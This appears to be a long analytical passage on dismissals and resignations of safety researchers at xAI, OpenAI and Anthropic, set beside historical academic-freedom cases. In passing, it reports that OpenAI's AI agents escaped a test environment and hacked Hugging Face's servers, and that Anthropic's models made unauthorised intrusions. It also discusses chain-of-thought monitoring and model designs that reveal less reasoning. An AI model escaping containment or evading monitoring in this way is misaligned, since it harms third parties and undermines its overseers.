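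The complaint mainly portrays Musk as someone whose instructions Ba ignored. It alleges that Musk expected lawful conduct and proper safety tests, and that in August he had to intervene after Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in the European Union. On 12 September Kim briefed Musk on the bias project. Musk allegedly remarked that Ba could not name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models. The complaint also says Musk wanted Grok to reject anything he considered "woke", so he and Kim may have had different ideas of how an unbiased model would respond.

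Three days after that briefing, shortly before Kim was due to demonstrate his findings to the company's leaders, Ba took him to an interview room. Ba allegedly said the safety project was "not working out" and that they should part. Kim telephoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who objected that there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and, according to Kim, reported that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim then wrote to Musk asking for his job back and received no answer.

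If Kim can prove that the reasons given for his dismissal changed, this will help him show pretext. The timing also helps him. But his account of Ba's second conversation with Hendrycks is second-hand, and Hendrycks is not a neutral witness because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, as CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. An employer can act for both reasons, but saving on shares would explain the dismissal even if nobody minded his warnings.

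xAI and SpaceX did not respond to reporters when Kim sued, and no ruling on his claims is known. Ba had left xAI in February 2026. Kim's lawyers rely on California statutes that protect employees who report suspected breaches of the law, which is why they connect his safety warnings to existing rules on weapons, discrimination and misleading consumers.

By Kim's own account, Musk did not order the dismissal. Whether he allowed it depends on whether he read the message. He could have overruled Ba, but he runs several companies and may have missed a late-night plea from one engineer. Kim's lawyers may also have had a tactical reason to separate the two men, since doing so lets them present Ba as defying company policy. But Kim is suing Musk's companies, so he seems unlikely to have invented an account that clears Musk of ordering the dismissal.

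### Stated reasons and routes of appeal

| Employee | Founder's part | Employer's stated reason | Where the employee could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | None known | She had resigned; her email was unfit for a manager | Pichai; the courts |
| Mitchell | None known | She moved confidential files | The courts |
| Lochridge | Rush took part directly | He rejected the lead engineer's assurances | OSHA; the courts |
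| SpaceX eight | Musk gave the order, they allege | They wrote and distributed the letter | The labour board, until 2026; the courts |
| De Kraker | None known | He disclosed confidential information, by his account | The courts |
| Kim | Musk did not answer his plea, he alleges | His project was "not working out" | Musk; the courts |

Confidentiality was an issue for Mitchell, Lochridge and De Kraker, but it was not equally important in each case. Google alleged that Mitchell had transferred thousands of files, which an investigator could check against the company's computer records. De Kraker had mentioned a product that Musk was already advertising. OceanGate's complaint about Lochridge is the most troubling, because a company that treats the condition of its vessel as a trade secret can accuse almost anyone of disclosing secrets if they report a danger.

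The other reasons were matters of judgment, such as the quality of a paper, the tone of an email or the progress of a project. A manager can give such reasons without producing a record, and an outsider would struggle to disprove them. SpaceX's reason was the easiest to verify, and the company could state it openly because it believed the law allowed it to dismiss people for the letter.

Everyone could in principle go to court, but it was slow and expensive, and Lochridge gave up within a year. Google had stopped forcing employees into arbitration after a walkout in 2018, so Gebru and Mitchell could have sued in public, though neither is known to have done so.

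Employees could appeal internally only to people who had made the decision or who answered to the same superiors. Hendrycks objected immediately but could not stop Ba. Bengio, who managed Gebru, learned of her supposed resignation afterwards. At OceanGate, Rush had made the decision and was the only person to whom Lochridge could have appealed. The founder's control therefore limited employees' options even when he had no part in the dismissal, because nobody below him could be sure of reversing it. The closest thing to an internal check was Google's plan to have human resources staff review sensitive departures, but those staff work for the executives whose decisions they would review.

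## OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers

No founder has legal control of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, a co-founder and its chief executive, does not hold a majority of the votes to elect its directors, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The directors can dismiss Altman, and an earlier board did so in November 2023, though he returned within days.

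OpenAI is therefore a useful comparison with SpaceX and xAI. It too has dismissed experts who disagreed with its leaders about safety or security. If any of those dismissals was retaliation, then retaliation does not require founder control, and an at-will contract and a manager who wants someone gone may be enough.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, along with Pavel Izmailov, who researched reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused both men of leaking information. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

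Aschenbrenner, however, says OpenAI told him that a security memo he had written was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning", according to *OpenAI #8*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The memo was about protecting OpenAI's models and algorithms from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and he sent it to the board after a major security incident. The post also records his claim that human resources staff gave him an official warning for sending it and called his worry about Chinese spying racist. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers about six months before his dismissal.

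Aschenbrenner is the only public source for this remark, and OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If OpenAI did make the remark, it is direct evidence of motive, which is rare in such disputes, and it would mean that the company punished an employee for warning its board.

Izmailov's dismissal gives OpenAI's version some support, because he had no publicly known quarrel with management over security. But Aschenbrenner says that before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's "loyalty" and his actions during the board crisis. None of these questions would help establish whether a document was confidential.

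Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president in charge of product policy, the rules on how people may use the company's products. She opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*.

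OpenAI gave Beiermeister discrimination as the reason for her dismissal, not her objection to the erotica feature, and an employer that finds discrimination has good legal grounds to act on it. If the colleague complained before she objected to the feature, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI invented the problem to silence her. A complaint that came later, or that a manager had encouraged, would look more suspicious. OpenAI has published neither the date of the complaint nor its findings.

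### What Korbak, Balesni and Wang were working on

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the same hour. All three had been trying to keep the company's AI models open to inspection, or to slow their development.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought, and may catch a model planning something it should not do. In 2025, before either joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, some AI company employees were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning.

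Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by *Hindustan Times* as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it.

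Korbak's contact with outsiders resulted from an accident. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, to make a limited inquiry, and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access.

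METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak had a professional reason to talk to him. The two used OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app that the company does not control.

Wang's main concern was the speed of development. According to the letter the three later published, she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. In July she and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter on the subject.

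All three had shared their opinions on X before OpenAI dismissed them, in posts that thezvi quotes. Wang wrote that it was hard to exaggerate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Balesni identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10 percent. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

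### The leak inquiry and the meetings

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki publicly called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

The company's security investigators called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set these messages to auto-delete. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to *The Information*, and told the *Journal* that he never shares such information with reporters.

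About a week later, OpenAI summoned each of the three to a separate meeting at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to Thursday 1 October. OpenAI's statement of Friday 9 October is consistent with this, placing them in the previous week. The date also fits NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, which reported that the three had been silent for a week when they published their letter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) dates the letter to Thursday 8 October.

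The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to continue to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on such contact, so that everyone would know what the company allowed.

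OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces in full. They agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors, and praised the three for being willing to "challenge ideas". They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

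### Three accounts and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI gave the three different reasons in person, by their own accounts. Its public statements mostly treat them as a group.

| Researcher | Reason given in person, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels, and communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
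| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details | As for Korbak |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to end her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself |

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that he got no details of what he had said or when, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a National Public Radio (NPR) report. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put its concerns in writing and predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual". He and Korbak said they had lost their jobs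 for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*).

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, but its wording doesn't make clear whether it meant each of them or the group as a whole. It added that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

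Unlike the other two cases, Wang's does not depend on contact with Greenblatt. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian report *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*. She says that she asked OpenAI to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but that it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message addressed to the executive and, by her account, told the executive at once and did not share the contents.

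When the *Journal* asked about this, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. She may have meant that OpenAI objected to what Wang read, or how often, and not to her having the password. But Wang says access to the email was the only reason she received, and OpenAI has not publicly given another.

### Signs of pretext

The timing is suspicious but can support either side. OpenAI dismissed the three about a month after METR published its report on Hugging Face, which had caused national alarm, and while Balesni was pressing the company to give up a type of design that could make its models more capable. But all three had been dissenting for some time and had kept their jobs. The change in September was that somebody leaked a secret. An employer that cared only about the leak would have acted at about the same time as one that used it as an excuse to remove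 its critics. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether any executive wanted the three to leave before The Information published its story.

A better test is how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The investigators questioned people besides the three, but OpenAI has not said how many or what happened to them. Korbak says that disappearing messages are basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If so, some of his former colleagues presumably use them too. The company has also said that many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations. Pretext would be much more plausible if OpenAI had found similar chats on the phone of someone who had not criticised it and had let that person stay.

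Wang's signature on the July letter is a poor explanation for her dismissal by itself. More than a thousand people at the leading companies signed, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed others for it. Her stronger argument is that OpenAI's research leaders promised in the company's own statement to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. Opening the wrong email and reporting it immediately seems to be such a mistake, so either OpenAI does not believe her account or it did not apply this standard to her.

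OpenAI's stated reason is also vague. Unlike Google in Margaret Mitchell's case, OpenAI has named no specific act, document, recipient or date. It may have good reasons for saying little in public, since it generally keeps employment matters private, and describing a leaked design could confirm the leak. Other developers also keep model designs secret. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to discuss model architectures with them.

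These reasons do not explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the three, who already know what they sent to Greenblatt. Its lawyers may have wanted to avoid writing anything that could become evidence in a lawsuit. Such caution would be lawful and common, but it leaves the three unable to answer the charge in the way a professor could at a university hearing.

OpenAI's explanation has expanded. In its first comment, before it named anyone, it said that three people had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information and had mishandled it outside company procedures. On 9 October it also alleged a breach of trust. It then told NPR that there had been repeated violations, and later in the month it referred to a "pattern of misconduct", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported.

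These versions do not contradict one another, which counts in OpenAI's favour. It has said from the beginning that the issue was sensitive information, and the word "accessing" in its first statement fits what it told Wang. But its later statements made the accusation more serious without making it more specific. Korbak says he heard only one reason from OpenAI, his communication with METR, while the company told reporters that the misconduct went further.

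A third possibility, besides a real leak and a pretext, is that OpenAI honestly suspected the wrong people. Its investigators believed that Greenblatt was the source, and found that employees in touch with him had set their messages to disappear. Unable to read messages that might have cleared the researchers, the investigators may have assumed they were guilty. A dismissal on these grounds could be unfair without being pretextual. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" and a lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

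Aschenbrenner's case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its similarity to the 2026 case can be explained in two ways. In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI accused a safety researcher who had gone to the board, or to a board member, of sharing information with outsiders. A critic can see a habit of using confidentiality rules against dissenters, but OpenAI can reply that it enforces them consistently and that safety researchers break them more often because they have more outside contacts.

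On the public evidence, Wang's dismissal is the hardest for OpenAI to justify, because the company has qualified the only specific reason it is said to have given her. Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend on messages that may no longer exist. Other records could still settle much of the dispute:

- the policy on outside contact as it stood in the summer of 2026, and any written permission for Balesni to talk to Greenblatt
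- Wang's request to end her access, and the log of which messages she opened and when
- the investigators' report, including what they found on other employees' phones
- what the people who decided on the dismissals wrote to one another before and during the inquiry.

OpenAI holds nearly all of these and has not said who made the decision. The directors had the authority to question it, unlike anyone at OceanGate when Stockton Rush dismissed David Lochridge. However, no published account mentions a review by the board or by anyone outside management before the meetings. The three wrote to the board after losing their jobs.

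### Congress, California and new rules on contact

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about three "apparent whistleblowers" OpenAI had dismissed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

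The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers said OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the report is right, staff could raise concerns without getting much of a response, but this does not explain why OpenAI dismissed the three.

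California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court will not have to decide whether the dismissals were lawful. The case may still reveal internal records of how managers responded to safety warnings. No lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang has come to light.

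The same day, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will assess its safety work. The agreements contain some of the first published rules on contact between OpenAI staff and outsiders since the dismissals. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

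thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The three had asked for clear rules, and these are fairly clear, at least for the assessors. The rules would have spared Korbak some uncertainty about whom he could talk to and how. But an employee who is not on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo about a problem privately now knows that OpenAI will find out before the conversation can go far. Wang had already said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

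## What press coverage and reputation changed

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang published their letter to OpenAI's board a week after the company dismissed them. Many experts before them had also gone to the press once they had nobody left to appeal to inside their organisations. Press coverage doesn't change who has a vote, so it works only by influencing people whose cooperation the person in control still needs.

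### Whose cooperation a controller needs

Recruits and remaining staff matter most where few people can do the work. When David Starr Jordan pleaded with Jane Stanford to keep Edward Ross, he raised the risk of losing recruits. Remaining staff can also judge better than outsiders whether management's explanation is true.

Customers can stop buying from a company, but few follow its employment disputes. Investors cannot outvote a founder with most of the votes, but they can pay less for the shares, which matters to a founder who plans to sell some. Legislators can do more than either group because they can summon a founder to testify and can pass laws the founder must obey.

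Bad press may not deter the invented founder with 15 percent of the equity from removing a critic. Suppose the removal is worth $3 million to the founder, and the coverage costs the company $10 million in lost recruits and sales. The founder bears $1.5 million of that loss and still comes out $1.5 million ahead. The founder would end up worse off only if the coverage also did more than $1.5 million of damage to the founder personally. On this reasoning, coverage that embarrasses the founder by name should have more effect than coverage that embarrasses the company, because the other shareholders bear most of the company's losses.

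American professors learned to use such pressure more than a century ago. Haberler traced public and academic argument from 1890 to 1929 and found that professors consistently linked academic freedom to publicity. They used publicity to raise the standing of their profession and to do "symbolic damage" to the institutions and people in its way. He describes a relative decline in this effort during the 1920s. Because he studied what people said and wrote about academic freedom, his work is better evidence of the professors' aims than of their results.

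Research on consumer boycotts comes closer to measuring results. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King used newspaper reports to study boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, so he could not include boycotts that no newspaper covered. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received more media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already fallen. These findings are only a rough guide to dismissals, because boycott organisers can threaten a company's sales and a dismissed researcher usually cannot.

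### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of publicity reversing a rule came at OpenAI in May 2024. The rule concerned equity, which made up much of many employees' pay. Employees received units in the company that vested, or became theirs to keep, after a set period. People in Silicon Valley generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned.

OpenAI (2024) told departing employees, in its standard exit letter, that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The release worked as follows:

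- Employees kept their vested units, and OpenAI treated this as its side of the bargain.
- They gave up legal claims against the company, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.
- They promised not to make disparaging statements to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date.
- They had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family.
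- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

The release made exceptions for giving information to government agencies and for rights that employees cannot sign away, but not for talking to a journalist about safety.

Employees therefore gave up the right to criticise OpenAI and got only what they already owned. A court might have refused to enforce such a bargain, but employees had to risk a large part of their savings to find out, and the release sent disputes to private arbitration. In at least two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one former employee hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned him instead that he might not be able to sell them. OpenAI was private and decided who could take part in its occasional share sales, so being excluded could have made his units nearly worthless to him.

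Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to TIME, he stood to lose about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised when he joined, but he had not promised not to criticise OpenAI.

The news site Vox broke the story on Friday 17 May. The software developer Simon Willison quoted its central passage on his blog, including the detail that a former employee would violate the agreement merely by acknowledging it. Many current employees had not known what they would have to sign when they left.

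Sam Altman apologised the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". On 22 May Vox published leaked documents with executives' signatures, and Gizmodo noted that these suggested Altman had known. In April 2023 he had signed papers that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before the story.

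On the day of the second article, Altman, Kwon and another executive answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Six days after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the clauses on disparagement or recruiting its staff. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose his equity.

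OpenAI's retreat was partial. It kept any non-disparagement clause that bound both sides, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing only "a majority" of former employees. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. The others' silence was hard to interpret because anyone still under the agreement could not say so. On share sales, OpenAI said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change.

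Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with making OpenAI back down, and the dates support them. By Kwon's account, managers had known about the provision for a month, but the company released former employees from it only after the articles appeared. Coverage probably worked because the rule threatened the savings of everyone at OpenAI, which gave staff the company could not easily replace a personal reason to be angry. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never taken back any units, giving up the threat also cost the company no money.

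The new rule did not persuade safety researchers to stay. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's count that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing their concerns.

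### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had not been dismissed, and he accused no manager of mistreating him. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from very large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of irresponsibility and wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade.

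The posts had nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. They had more than 100 million by the next day, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' equity began vesting only after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answered a common suspicion that talk of dangerous AI is a form of advertising, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He was disagreeing with a strategy rather than disclosing misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

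Two colleagues supported him publicly while keeping their jobs, which made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were more worried than junior ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic is not known to have disciplined either of them. Within days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind announced that they had left too. Both joined METR, the non-profit that had examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*).

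Politicians of both parties responded within a day or two. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning", and his House colleague Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of the House. Democrats used the posts to promote bills they already supported. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction.

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent representatives only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, did not attend even after receiving a subpoena. Legislators also asked about the dismissal of OpenAI's three researchers. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, said that she had not been involved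 in the decision and that the company had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

Kokotajlo testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. He had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and more than two years later he was able to criticise it under his own name.

AI executives also began to talk about slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Coxon's posts were only part of the reason. Two days before them, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules for every company. In July, more than a thousand AI company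 employees had asked for ways to slow development. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose their risks to investors.

The executives' statements had not yet changed much in practice. OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Kokotajlo (2026) told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the companies "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet", and suggested judging any slowdown by whether their progress towards automating AI research visibly slowed. Coxon, who was more trusting, told an interviewer that the people running the companies were sincere and that Congress should let them regulate themselves while it worked on a longer-term framework, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

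### The resignation and the Hugging Face hack

Coxon's posts appeared while legislators were already worried about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, so the effects of the resignation are easy to confuse with those of the hack. Anthropic had also reported unauthorised intrusions by its own models, and its report and OpenAI's announcement came about a week apart.

The subject of each official action helps to separate the effects of the posts from those of the hack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September, two days after the posts, but he asked OpenAI about the hack. Senator Chris Van Hollen cited the hack the same day in asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Senate hearing where Kokotajlo spoke was about attacks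 by AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend and that a legal group had sued OpenAI over the hack the day before.

Investigators and courts can establish who broke into which computers and whether this was illegal, but they cannot rule on a prediction that AI will cause human extinction. The hack would probably have led to most of these inquiries even without Coxon.

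His posts may have affected their timing and how many politicians joined in. OpenAI had disclosed the hack as early as July. Hawley's letter to Altman also mentioned that week's warnings from Anthropic researchers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Luna's request for a special session was a more direct response to those warnings. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces a thread in which Coxon himself wrote that warning shots like the hack had made agreements to slow development "more viable". Without the hack, far fewer people might have listened to him.

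### What happened afterwards in each case

The table compares the experts' cases and includes changes that publicity may not have caused. "None known" means that there is no known public record of a payment or new rule.

| Person, employer and year | Reinstated | Compensated | Rule changed | Control changed | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemis, Chicago, 1895 | No | None known | None known | No | Ran Cleveland's waterworks |
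| Andrews, Brown, 1897 | Yes, left in 1898 | None known | None known | No | Chancellor at Nebraska |
| Ross, Stanford, 1900 | No | Salary to the end of July | Elected professors review dismissals from 1904 | Founder gave up her powers in 1903 | Professor at Wisconsin |
| Howard, Stanford, 1901 | No | None known | As for Ross | As for Ross | Professor at Nebraska |
| Russell, Barnes Foundation, 1942 | No | $20,000 | None known | No | Returned to Cambridge; Nobel Prize in 1950 |
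| Reichard, George Washington, 1959 | No | Salary for the full term | New tenure regulations | No | Not known |
| Koch, Illinois, 1960 | No | None known | AAUP narrowed its own rule in 1964 | No | Not known |
| Salaita, Illinois, 2014 | No | $600,000, plus $275,000 in legal costs | None known | No | Taught in Beirut and Cairo |
| Lynn, New America, 2017 | No | None known | Think tank publishes each gift | No | Runs the Open Markets Institute |
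| Lochridge, OceanGate, 2018 | No | Settled, terms not known | None known | No, until Rush died in 2023 | Testified to the Coast Guard |
| Azarova, Toronto, 2020 | Offered the post, declined | None known | None known | New dean | Not known |
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | No | None known | Revised research review | No | Founded an AI research institute |
| Mitchell, Google, 2021 | No | None known | As for Gebru | No | Joined Hugging Face |
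| Eight employees, SpaceX, 2022 | No | Lawsuit continues | None known | No | Not known |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | No | None known | None known | No | Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Had resigned | Kept his vested equity | Exit agreements | No | Leads the AI Futures Project |
| De Kraker, xAI, 2025 | Had resigned | None known | None known | No | Not known |
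| Kim, xAI, 2025 | No | No ruling known | None known | No | President of the Center for AI Safety |
| Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | No | None known | None known | No | Not known |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Had resigned | Gave up unvested equity | None known | No | Campaigns for AI regulation |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | No | None known | Rules for outside assessors' contact with staff | No | Not known |

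Only Andrews went back. Azarova received an offer but declined it. Both had dealt with universities under donor pressure, where no founder had final authority. Nobody returned to an organisation while a founder controlled it. An employer that reinstates a critic has to admit a mistake and then work with that person. If it adopts a new rule instead, it can present the dispute as a fault in its procedures.

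The two largest known payments, to Russell and Salaita, followed lawsuits. Press coverage may have made Illinois more willing to settle, but a judge had also ruled that Salaita's contract claim could go ahead. Only at Stanford did a founder give up control during her lifetime, and Jane Stanford had started the transfer before the quarrel.

These experts' later careers may give too favourable a picture of what happens after dismissal. Several were well known before they lost their posts, others became well known because of the dispute, and people who found no comparable work are harder to trace.

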